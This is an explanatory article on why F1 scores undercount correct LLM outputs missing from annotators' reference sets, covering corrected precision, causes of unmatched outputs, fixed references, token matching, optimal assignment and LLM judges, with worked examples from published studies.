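# Correct outputs missing from the reference: why F1 undervalues LLMs and how to assess what it leaves out

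## How F1 scores an output that the annotators did not record

The answer to some tasks is a list, such as every side effect mentioned in a medical report or every weakness in a scientific paper. To measure how well a program does such a task, evaluators usually compare its output with a *reference set*, a list of answers that human annotators wrote down for the same material (also called the ground truth or gold labels). The usual summary is the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that rises when the program returns answers on the list and falls when it returns answers that are not.

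F1 is a fair measure if the annotators' list of correct answers is complete, but a correct answer missing from the list lowers F1 exactly as much as a wrong one. This problem existed before large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they have made it worse because they answer in their own wording and often return things that the annotators never recorded.

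### Where a reference set comes from

The people who write reference sets are either specialists in the subject or crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small paid jobs. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes a well-run project, in which annotators follow written guidelines that define what counts as an answer. The researchers check each batch of labelled texts and, if the quality is too low, retrain the annotators or rewrite the guidelines before the next batch. In the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues examined, researchers usually settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This works for yes-or-no labels, but when annotators list answers, it drops any answer that only one of three noticed.

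Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction* that the reference misses correct answers because annotators usually have to follow a fixed scheme, which is a compromise between cost and precision. In their example, an LLM gives the nationality of the Hong Kong politician Tung Chee-hwa as Chinese, which is plausible but not in the reference.

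Annotators also differ in their judgement. For *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people read 199 abstracts and marked those that named a relevant cohort (a group of people whom researchers follow over time). The published scores imply that one reader marked 30 abstracts and the other 45, with 26 in common. If the first reader's list is the reference and the second reader's list is the output, the second reader gets an F1 of 0.69.

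In the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, the information-retrieval researcher C. J. van Rijsbergen accepts that relevance is subjective but says that people's differences are too small to invalidate experiments. He was writing about document search, where a panel of experts judges whether a document is relevant to a question. His conclusion applies less well to open lists, where people have to find the answers before they can judge them. It is safer to treat a reference set as a sample of the correct answers, containing those that particular people noticed, under particular guidelines, in the time they had.

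### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose annotators read a stack of medical case reports and record 40 pairs, each consisting of a drug and a side effect. System A, an LLM, reads the same reports and returns 50 pairs. A scoring program then compares the two lists, allowing each output to match one reference item at most, and finds 25 matches. That gives three counts:

- true positives, the outputs that match a reference item: 25
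- false positives, the outputs that match nothing: 25
- false negatives, the reference items that no output matches: 15

Precision is the share of the system's outputs that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Precision = true positives / all outputs = 25 / 50 = 0.50

Recall = true positives / all reference items = 25 / 40 = 0.625

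F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.556

Precision and recall come from research on document search, and van Rijsbergen's chapter traces them to a list of six measurable quantities that Cyril Cleverdon drew up in 1966. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* traces F1, their harmonic mean, to ecology, where Dice and Sørensen introduced it independently in the 1940s. Van Rijsbergen rediscovered it in the 1970s, and the name F1 dates from 1992. If a system returned every pair of words in the text, its recall would be near 1 but its precision would be near 0. Its F1 would also be near 0, because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers.

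The same score has a simpler form:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (all outputs + all reference items) = 50 / 90 = 0.556

Each output that fails to match adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If system A had returned only the 25 pairs that match, its F1 would have been 50/65, or 0.77.

Van Rijsbergen's definition of recall divides by the number of documents that are actually relevant, which assumes that someone has identified them. An LLM evaluation uses the annotators' list as a substitute for that set. A "false positive" is therefore an *unmatched output*, which the scoring program could not pair with any reference item, and it may be right or wrong. An unmatched output that is wrong is a *true error*.

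### Crediting the correct outputs

To tell the two apart, somebody has to check each unmatched output against the source and the rules of the task, a step known as adjudication. Suppose a checker compares system A's 25 unmatched pairs with the case reports and finds that 12 are correct but were overlooked by the annotators. The *valid fraction*, or *v*, is the share of unmatched outputs that are correct, here 12/25 or 0.48. Adding the 12 pairs to the annotators' 40 gives an *extended reference* of 52.

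| | Original reference | Extended reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference items | 40 | 52 |
| Outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Outputs that match | 25 | 37 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.556 | 0.73 |

The general formula for precision is:

Corrected precision = (matched + *v* × unmatched) / all outputs

For system A, this gives (25 + 0.48 × 25) / 50 = 0.74. The formula is useful because evaluators can estimate *v* from a sample instead of checking everything.

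*Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (Yen, 2026) made this correction for a system that finds objects in photographs. An LLM names the objects and a second program draws a box around each. The reference was COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators had boxed objects of 80 kinds. Of the system's 27,273 boxes, 55.5% matched a box in COCO. Yen checked 296 of the rest and estimated *v* at 0.73, which raises precision to about 88%. Two other annotators, who could not see the system's labels, put *v* at 0.66 and 0.77, which would give 85% and 90%. An error of ten points in *v* changes precision by only about four and a half points, because *v* applies only to the unmatched boxes.

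Recall is harder to correct. Its denominator should be the number of correct pairs in the case reports, but checking system A's outputs can add only pairs that system A returned. Pairs that both the annotators and system A missed are still absent from the extended reference. If there are eight of these, the true total is 60 and recall is 37/60, or 0.62, slightly below the figure before the correction. If there are 20, recall is 0.51. The recall of 0.71 in the table is therefore an upper estimate, and so is the F1 of 0.73.

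There is an argument for leaving recall at the original 0.625. If the annotators' 40 pairs were a random sample of all the correct pairs, the share of them that system A found would be a fair estimate of the share it found overall. The 12 added pairs are not a random sample. They were added because system A found them, so they can only raise recall. In practice, the original 40 are not random either. Annotators and programs both tend to catch whatever is most obvious in a text, so 0.625 is probably too high as well.

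Published formulas do not always account for this. Fan and colleagues proposed a score that credits correct unmatched outputs in both precision and recall. As printed, their recall formula adds the credit to the numerator but still divides by the size of the annotators' list. With full credit for each of the 12 pairs, system A's recall would be 37/40, or 0.93. Yen is more careful and corrects only precision, reasoning that the newly credited objects also enlarge the reference.

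### Five reasons for a failed match

The 12 correct pairs in the example are all omissions by the annotators. Real unmatched outputs are more of a mixture. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, went through the failures of GPT-3, an early LLM, at relation extraction, the task of finding pairs of things in a text and naming the relation between them. Volkanovska (2025), in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, sorted the errors of four LLMs from 2024 that had to label terms in scientific texts. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) deals with LLMs that look for weaknesses which a paper's authors do not mention. Between them they supply an example of each reason:

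1. Different wording: the reference has the climate model "WRF - UCM", and the output is "WRF-UCM".
2. An omission by the annotators: a patient becomes severely breathless after an injection of goserelin, and the reference lists only "flare" as a side effect.
3. An error in the reference: for a sentence about "U.S. Ambassador Vernon A. Walters", the reference has Walters living in the US, and the output has him working for it.
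4. A true statement outside the task: the task is to find weaknesses that the authors left unstated, and the output is one that they had stated.
5. A true error: the output labels an organisation as a living organism.

How to correct F1 for a correct output that is missing from the reference depends on whether the cause is a rewording, an omission or a reference error. Correcting an omission adds an item to the reference. Correcting a rewording does not, because the item is already there. Exact matching counts a rewording as both a false positive and a false negative, and both penalties should be removed. The same is true when a correct output replaces a mistaken reference item. If all 12 of system A's correct pairs had been rewordings of pairs that it otherwise missed, the reference would have stayed at 40 pairs, recall would be 0.925 and F1 would be 0.82, instead of the 0.73 that results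 from treating them as omissions. An evaluator who reports a corrected F1 therefore needs to separate these cases for the reader.

Reference errors are not rare. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, a standard dataset for relation extraction.

A true statement outside the task still counts as a false positive, and it should when the rules are clear. For *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal), an LLM extracted 77 experiments from published papers, eight of which matched nothing in the reference. Many of these failures happened because the LLM didn't follow its instructions, rather than because it made up values. When the rules are vague, the checker has to decide what counts. Yen's estimate of 73%, for example,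 includes boxes around sky, walls and the like as valid detections, and it drops to 63% without them.

True errors can be hard to spot. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) classifies 104 unmatched outputs from an LLM that tagged biomedical concepts. In 59 of them, the LLM had stretched a partial cue into a broader claim or drawn an inference that the passage did not support. These outputs are close to the text and sound right, so a checker has to compare them with the passage.

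The reasons are not always easy to separate. One sentence in Wadhwa and colleagues' data reports that Charles J. Guiteau shot President Garfield at a railroad station. The reference labels the relation between the two men "Kill", but GPT-3 returned "Shot_By", which was not on the list of permitted relations. That output could be a different wording for the same event, a breach of the task rules, or, since the sentence does not mention a death, a better answer than the reference.

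A scoring program cannot do this sorting, because it detects only that an output has no match. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) has an error category called "unannotated spans", for text that the LLM returned but the annotators had not marked. Volkanovska's equivalent is "possible candidates". For a biodiversity dataset, that category included guinea pigs and termites, which look like organisms the annotators missed, but also the names of people.

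### Why free text fails to match more often

Before LLMs, researchers usually handled these tasks with a classifier, a smaller model trained on labels from the same project that produced the test reference. A classifier marks words in the text and picks a category from a fixed list, so its answers have the same form as the reference. Wadhwa and colleagues allow that exact matching may be appropriate for small models with a lot of task-specific training, since their output is so standardized. An LLM generates free text, so the form of its answer can vary. If a user asks for the side effects of aspirin, one run may produce a bare list and the next may put much the same content into a sentence.

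A classifier trained on the annotators' labels also learns what those annotators leave out. If they regularly skip a certain kind of side effect, the classifier learns to skip it too, so it doesn't produce unmatched outputs of that kind. An LLM that works from instructions and a few examples has had little chance to learn the annotators' habits. Volkanovska's prompts contained at most five labelled sentences. The LLMs kept returning "GCM" (general circulation model) as the name of a climate model, whereas the annotators had marked it only sometimes, usually where the term was more specific. Similarly, the LLM behind *HUGO-CS* filled in fields with summaries of information already recorded elsewhere, where the human labellers had more often left a blank.

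The number of relations a model returns depends heavily on the prompt. *GENRES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about Marie Curie, who won her first Nobel Prize for work on radioactivity with her husband, Pierre. If the prompt supplies the two names and a fixed list of relations, the model returns a single word, "spouse". If it supplies only the permitted types of relation and entity, the model returns three relations. If it just asks for the relationships in the sentence, the model returns seven, two of which express the same marriage. Against a reference that contains only "spouse", nearly all of the seven would count as false positives.

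Fan and colleagues' results give some idea of how large the gap is for older models. On relation extraction, their more lenient score exceeded F1 by 34 to 39 points out of 100 for four small LLMs from 2023, but by less than 3 points for a model trained on the task. When the task was to identify the participants in an event, the trained model gained more than the LLMs did, 20 points compared with 5 to 12. But the LLMs' F1 scores on that task were below 1, and even their lenient scores were far below the trained model's, so most of their outputs were probably wrong.

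Part of the wording problem has eased since then. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, Flan-T5, a model from 2022, produced more than 120 different relation names on a dataset that permits five. The larger of Volkanovska's LLMs, released two years later, hardly ever used a category outside the permitted list. A prompt can list the permitted labels, but it is much harder to write one that conveys which correct answers a particular group of annotators missed, since the annotators themselves did not know.

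## The case for counting unmatched outputs as errors

Although some unmatched outputs are correct, there are good reasons to keep counting them all as errors. A fixed reference is the same for every system, and evaluators can reuse it with almost no effort. It also reflects what the user asked for, which evaluators can easily forget when an LLM returns something that sounds right.

### Why evaluators fix the reference in advance

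Fixing the list of answers before running any system prevents evaluators from adjusting it to suit a system they built or expected to win. If they add outputs to the list afterwards, the scores also depend on which systems' outputs they checked and how leniently. With a fixed list, anyone who has the outputs can recompute the score and get the same number. The score may be too low, but if it is too low by a similar amount for every system, it still shows which one is better.

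Building a reference takes far more work than scoring a system against it. *Concept annotation in the CRAFT corpus* (Bada, Eckert and colleagues, 2012) describes a collection of 97 biomedical articles in which experts marked every mention of certain concepts, such as cell types and biological processes. The work took tens of thousands of hours over more than four years, while a computer can score a new system against the result in a few seconds.

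Checking unmatched outputs, by contrast, takes an expert's time for each new system, because each can return new ones. The LLM pipeline in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, which tags passages with biological concepts, returned about five unmatched concepts per passage in a small sample. For a test set of 500 passages, an expert would have to make about 2,600 decisions.

Evaluators could also have a model score the outputs directly, without a reference. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022), which deals with translation and summarisation, objects that the scoring model itself would then predictably come out on top. The paper recommends spending the money on human-written references instead. Its objection does not depend on how good the scoring model is, so it still applies to today's much stronger models.

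### What the task rules settle

Annotators also follow written rules when they make a reference, and a sensible output can still break those rules. CoNLL-2003, a dataset for finding names in text, puts adjectives formed from names in a "miscellaneous" category. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from 2024, labelled "Permian" as a location instead. That label is understandable, but someone who wants a list of places doesn't want adjectives in it.

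The rules can also set the level of detail. In CRAFT, annotators mark a piece of text only if it means the same as a concept in the catalogue they use. If the catalogue has "vesicle" (a small sac in a cell) and nothing narrower, they leave "microvesicle" unmarked, even though a microvesicle is a vesicle.

An LLM that is given annotation guidelines may still not follow them. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs the same guidelines as their human annotators and asked them to mark people, places and organisations in 19 datasets in various languages. In one set of English texts, the humans marked 682 names and GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, marked 1,262. Even if GPT-5 mini found all 682, its other 580 outputs had no match, so its precision was at most 54%. Blevins and colleagues suspect that many of the extra items were generic references to organisations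 rather than names, though the counts alone can't confirm this.

A comparison with human annotators gives some support for counting unmatched outputs as errors. When two people annotated the same texts, the F1 between them averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the best-scoring LLM, Claude Sonnet 4. If the LLMs scored badly mainly because the reference had gaps, those gaps should have lowered the second person's score too. This isn't conclusive, since people who work from the same guidelines may overlook the same things.

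The pipeline in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* offers another way to estimate how many unmatched outputs break the rules. In one step, an LLM uses a summary of CRAFT's 47-page guidelines to remove concepts that do not comply. On 500 passages from CRAFT, this raised precision from 14% to 20% and lowered recall from 43% to 40%. Those figures imply that the LLM removed about a third of the outputs and that 97% of those were unmatched, compared with 86% of all outputs before this step.

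### What 104 unmatched outputs turned out to be

In *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026), the same research group then checked a sample of the remaining unmatched outputs by hand. The reference listed 37 concepts for the 20 passages in the sample, and the pipeline had returned 104 that matched none of them. The concepts come from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes that links each process to broader and narrower ones.

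Liu and colleagues accepted a concept as correct if the passage stated it or unambiguously implied it. Only 18 of the 104 passed, or 17.3%, which gives a *v* of 0.17. The other 86 were true errors. Liu and colleagues sorted them with a scheme that they call FP-TAX, which has five types:

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalisation | The LLM treats a partial observation as evidence of a broader process | The passage is about light-sensing cells in the eyes of mice, and the output is "animal organ development" | 31 |
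| Inferential overreach | The LLM adds a cause or mechanism that the passage does not give | The passage mentions that cells degenerate, and the output is "apoptotic process" (programmed cell death) | 28 |
| Lexical triggering | A keyword leads the LLM to a concept that often goes with it | The passage mentions the testis, and the output is "male gonad development" | 11 |
| Granularity mismatch | The LLM finds the right branch of the catalogue but the wrong level | The passage describes how one part of a light-sensing cell forms, and the output is "photoreceptor cell development" | 11 |
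| Semantic scope shift | The LLM picks a concept from an unrelated branch | The passage describes learning, and the output is a concept for memory | 5 |

Context over-generalisation accounts for 29.8% of the 104 unmatched outputs and inferential overreach for 26.9%. The paper describes these figures as shares of the true errors, but the two categories make up 36% and 33% of the 86 true errors.

An evaluator who counted every unmatched output from this pipeline as an error would therefore have been right 83% of the time. The pipeline's final precision on the 500 passages was 20%, and crediting the correct unmatched outputs, with a *v* of 0.17, would raise that to only 34%.

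The result may not carry over to other systems, since the LLMs were Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, two cheap models from 2024. The sample of twenty passages is also small. Even if the 104 outputs were independent of each other, the 95% confidence interval for *v* would run from about 11% to 26%.

The pipeline was also designed to keep concepts that a specialist might plausibly infer from a passage, even where the text did not require them. For example, its instructions allowed the LLM to infer from a report of raised pressure in the lungs that blood vessels have narrowed. By Liu and colleagues' standard, that looks like inferential overreach. Some of the 28 errors of this type may therefore have come from following instructions, and stricter instructions might have prevented them.

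### True statements that the source does not support

An unmatched output can be true and still be wrong for the task. Suppose system A, the LLM that lists drugs and side effects, reads a report about a patient who took aspirin and had no bleeding, and it returns "aspirin, stomach bleeding". Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, but a researcher counting cases would include one that never happened.

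Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, call this kind of addition "extrinsic correct" and count it as a hallucination, meaning content in an LLM's output that the source does not support. In their example, a news article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and a summary names the asteroid as Ryugu. The name is right, but the article doesn't give it, so a reader could not verify it there.

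Peisakhovsky and colleagues also asked four LLMs from 2024 to find the unsupported statements in such summaries. "Extrinsic correct" was the most common category among the statements each LLM missed. When annotators replaced the true detail with a false one of the same kind, such as another British city in place of London, detection rose to 88%. The LLMs seem to have missed the true details because these matched facts they had already learned, and an LLM that checks outputs for an evaluator could miss such details for the same reason.

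Some newer models still fill gaps from memory. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (October 2026) tested three recent LLMs on short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 celebrities. The LLMs had to label each person's occupation, age group and country using only the text. Some texts gave none of these, so the correct label for each was "cannot determine".

One such text was "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", for which GPT-5.6 Luna gave the occupation as entertainment. It supplied the celebrity's occupation for 17% of these texts, and never did so when the name was invented. Of the 359 labels it gave without support from the text, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so an evaluator who looked them up would have accepted them.

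The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered "cannot determine" every time, so LLMs can avoid the mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna also stopped making it when the prompt included a reminder that the person was not the celebrity. But telling GPT-5.6 Luna that annotators with low accuracy would be dropped from the project raised the figure for occupation from 17% to 26%. Wang and Song note that these errors affect only people whose names the model recognises, which can distort comparisons between groups.

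Evaluators drew the same distinction long before LLMs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to run a contest in which systems answered factual questions and cited a document for each answer. Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* lists four possible judgements, including "not supported" for a correct answer whose cited document did not back it up. Such answers received no credit. NIST's *QA Judgments* describes a compromise in which assessors' decisions went into both a "strict" score that counted unsupported answers as wrong and a "lenient" one that counted them as correct.

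When an output is meant to record what a document contains, as in most extraction tasks, adding something the document lacks corrupts the data, even if the addition is correct. Readers of summaries may welcome such additions, so *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with labelled hallucinations, classes them as "benign" if general knowledge supports them. Someone reading the news, for example, might be glad to learn the name of the asteroid.

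The argument fails if the task is only to answer a question correctly, because there is no source to be faithful to. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares two rules for this situation. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not entail, meaning the claim could be false even if the reference is true. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue.

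Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare". Both rules accept "Shakespeare" and reject "Marlowe" and "Shakespeare, who was born in London". Only the first rule rejects "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford", which is true but goes beyond the reference. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared their labels with the verdicts of seven LLM judges (LLMs that decide whether an answer is correct). Most judges agreed more closely with the people when the prompt described the second rule. Valjakka and colleagues do not object to the first rule for summaries and other tasks that depend on a source.

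### When the reference is only a sample

Counting unmatched outputs as errors makes most sense when written rules define what belongs in the reference and annotators have searched for everything that qualifies. CRAFT, which biologists annotated and a lead annotator reviewed, comes close to this. Even so, when two people independently annotated three of its articles, their agreement on biological processes and functions had an F1 between 0.78 and 0.84. Scoring one expert against the other would therefore count roughly a fifth of their answers as errors.

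Liu and colleagues found that only 18 of the 104 unmatched outputs were correct concepts, but adding those 18 to the 37 in the reference would enlarge it by almost half. The reference lacks them partly because its annotation dates from 2010. The Gene Ontology did not include one of the 18, "photoreceptor cell outer segment organization", until 2011.

The reference also had mistakes. For a passage about skin colour in mice, it listed "visual perception", apparently because the passage contains the phrase "visual boundary", and "parturition" (giving birth), apparently because of the word "postnatal". An LLM that made the same mistakes would have got credit for them.

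However, Liu and colleagues accepted concepts that a passage implied, whereas CRAFT's own rules require a piece of text with the same meaning as the concept. Some of the 18 might therefore not have qualified in 2010 even if the annotators had thought of them.

Annotation rules can also be vague or go out of date. CoNLL-2003's "miscellaneous" category is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes. Llama 3.1 8B lost points for marking "Super 12", a rugby competition, because the annotators had not marked it, though another annotator could easily have done so. The term "adenomatous polyposis coli", from a dataset of disease names, can refer to a disease or to a gene. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) predicts that experts who redid the annotation today would prefer the gene.

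The case for counting unmatched outputs as errors is weakest when nobody tried to find every correct answer. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their test from an older dataset, in which annotators had explained what was wrong with news summaries so that others could revise them, a purpose that didn't require listing every error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest further errors and checked each suggestion themselves. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent were found to contain at least one. Scored against the original list, a system that found all 2,131 errors and nothing else would have had a precision of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.87, even though all 504 of its "false positives" were correct.

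## The case for looser matching against the same reference

Many outputs fail to match only because they are written differently from the reference, like "WRF-UCM" for "WRF - UCM". The annotators recorded the right answer and the model produced it, so the comparison is at fault. Evaluators who take this view keep the fixed reference and its advantages, but replace the scoring program with one that accepts the same answer written differently.

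Most of the research on this comes from question answering, where the reference is usually one short answer or a few versions of it.

### Exact match and token F1

The strictest comparison is exact match, which accepts an output only if it is identical to a reference answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, uses a version that ignores punctuation and articles such as "the". *SQuAD* measured human performance by scoring one person's answers against a reference made of other people's answers to the same questions, and only 77.0% matched. Most of the mismatches came from non-essential words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough".

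*SQuAD* therefore also reports token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It applies the F1 formula to the words of a single answer instead of the items of a list:

Token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

Without "the", "movement of the monsoon trough" has four words, and "monsoon trough" shares two of them. Token F1 is therefore 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the program takes the highest score. People scored 86.8% by this measure.

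But two answers can share words without sharing a meaning. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, discuss a question about what, apart from sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" also gets 0.67, although it is close to the opposite of the right answer. Their other examples include:

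| Reference | Output | Token F1 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes, because the question asks what types of teachers are retiring |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

Bulian and colleagues had people compare the reference answers with the outputs of several systems that predate today's LLMs. Of the pairs that did not match exactly, the raters judged 55% to be equivalent, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Equivalent answers occurred at every level of token F1 above zero, so an answer that scores 0.6 is not twice as correct as one that scores 0.3. Token F1 came closer to the raters' judgement when a question had more reference answers, but collecting more of them costs money.

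Researchers have also built replacements for token F1 that need little computing power. Bulian and colleagues trained a small model on their human ratings to predict whether two answers are equivalent. *PEDANTS* (2024) adapts the rules for marking answers in trivia competitions, but it does little better than counting shared words when the text contains words that were not in its training data.

### Pairing the items of two lists

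When the answer is a list, the scoring program must first pair the outputs with reference items. Suppose the reference for a medical report contains "chest pain" and "severe chest pain at night", and a model returns "severe chest pain" and "chest pain". A simple program might take the outputs in order and give each one the closest item that is still free. It would pair "severe chest pain" with "chest pain", because their token F1 is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the longer item. That would leave the output "chest pain" paired with "severe chest pain at night", even though the reference contains an identical item.

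Optimal assignment avoids this. The program measures the similarity of every output to every reference item, then chooses the one-to-one pairs with the highest total similarity. In the example, it pairs "chest pain" with "chest pain" and the two longer phrases with each other, for a total of 1.75 instead of 1.37.

The one-to-one rule stops a model from earning credit twice by repeating an answer in different words, but it can also be unfair. If the annotators recorded "nausea and vomiting" as one item and the model returns "nausea" and "vomiting" separately, only one of the two outputs can be matched.

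### Asking an LLM whether two answers mean the same

An LLM judge that sees the question, the reference answer and the output can replace word counting. Judging the output is easier than answering the question, since the judge already has an answer to compare it with.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested how much difference this makes on about 1,000 questions from each of four extractive question answering datasets. In this task, the answer is normally a phrase from a passage that the model receives with the question. Quoref tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to, DROP involves counting and arithmetic, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require several steps of reasoning.

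Eight LLMs from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions. Three other LLMs (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) then judged every answer that failed exact match. These are the scores, in percent, for the answers of one model, Qwen 2 72B:

| Dataset | Exact match | Token F1 | Mistral as judge | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | 45.5 | 62.3 | 91.8 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
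| DROP | 13.9 | 25.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 | 55.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 91.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.1 | 48.0 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 78.5 |

Across all models, datasets and judges, the gap between exact match and the judge's score ranged from 16 to 82 points. The largest gap was for Mixtral 8x7B on HotpotQA, where 7.1% of answers matched exactly but Llama 3.3 70B judged 89.0% correct.

Many of the failures were trivial. For a question about how many field goals a football team made from a certain distance, the reference is "2", and one output was a full sentence beginning "Two field goals". The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step but none to keep the answer short, so a better prompt would probably have closed part of the gap.

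Looser string matching can recover some of the correct answers that exact matching rejects, but it can still miss many. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told chat models to answer 400 trivia questions in a few words. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched the reference exactly for 58% of the questions, but human graders accepted 91.5%. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the figures were 0.25% and 56.5%. Accepting any output that contained a reference answer raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 70%, still more than 20 points below the human graders' figure.

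To check the judges, two members of Ho and colleagues' team labelled 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect. They then calculated each method's correlation with these labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means none. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1, compared with 0.65 (Mistral), 0.75 (Llama) and 0.85 (Qwen) for the judges.

The figure for exact match is probably too low, because the labelled sample seems to contain mostly questions on which exact match fails. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched the reference exactly, although 61% of its answers on Quoref did.

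The reference can also contain errors. Ho and colleagues started with 200 questions for this check and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong. The correlation of 0.85 applies only to the remaining 161.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how many correct answers exact match misses. They sampled up to 1,000 answers per question from three small LLMs, to questions such as who a person is married to or who wrote a book. Simple prompts did not work well enough for their judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, so they gave it a procedure for each type of question. For marriages, the steps were:

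1. Check that the reference answer is a person. If not, report a faulty reference.
2. Check that the output is a person. If not, reject it.
3. If both are the same person, accept the output.
4. Otherwise, confirm that they are different people, then reject the output.

Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of the judge's verdicts by hand. They estimated that the judge found nearly all the correct answers and that 91% to 100% of those it accepted were correct, depending on the type of question. Exact match found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers. However, their counts suggest that they included each distinct wording only once. If a model usually gives the standard wording and only occasionally a variant, exact match would find a larger share of the correct answers in ordinary use.

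Ho and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from simple prompts. Qwen 2.5 72B's judgments agreed most closely with people's, at 0.91, when the prompt left out the passage. The model is about five times the size of the judge in *Inside-Out*, which may be why it needed less guidance.

### How ListQA scores a list

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, combine optimal assignment with an LLM judge. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, which annotators compiled from Wikipedia tables. The models normally have to answer from memory. Scoring has five steps:

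1. A program splits the reference and the model's answer into separate items.
2. It measures the word overlap between each output and each reference item.
3. It finds the one-to-one pairs with the highest total overlap.
4. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Any output without a partner is automatically incorrect.
5. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 as usual, counting only the correct pairs as matches.

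One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The reference lists *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. The model's four outputs score as follows:

| Output | Partner in the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Wonderlus* | None | Incorrect |
| *Gaia* | *Gaia* | Correct |
| *Poppie Nongena* | *Poppie Nongena* | Correct |
| *Vaselinetjie* | *Vaselinetjie* | Correct |

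*Wonderlus* was nominated in 2017 but did not win, and the model missed *Kanarie*. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75.

For two lists of ten items, the assignment step reduces the judge's work from 100 decisions, one for every possible pair, to ten. Judging the whole list at once would take even less work, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that it agreed poorly with human graders. A judge given a mostly plausible list tends to accept all of it.

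Their method agreed with human graders much better. The graders marked 3,313 list items, and the F1 scores based on their marks had a correlation of 0.965 with the judge's. The program also paired 99.7% of items correctly, even though it relied on word overlap. That accuracy may be harder to achieve on other tasks, because many of the items in *ListQA* are names, which a model usually writes in much the same way as the reference. In a medical report, "dyspnoea" and "severe breathlessness" have no words in common, so the program couldn't pair them by word overlap.

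Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also calculated F1 without the judge, counting a pair as correct if its word overlap was above 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 34 models, scored 67.7 out of 100 with the judge and 68.8 without it on questions that ask for a plain list. Wording therefore made little difference for a strong model that followed the format. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which hardly ever followed the format for plain lists, scored 48.4 with the judge and 33.2 without it.

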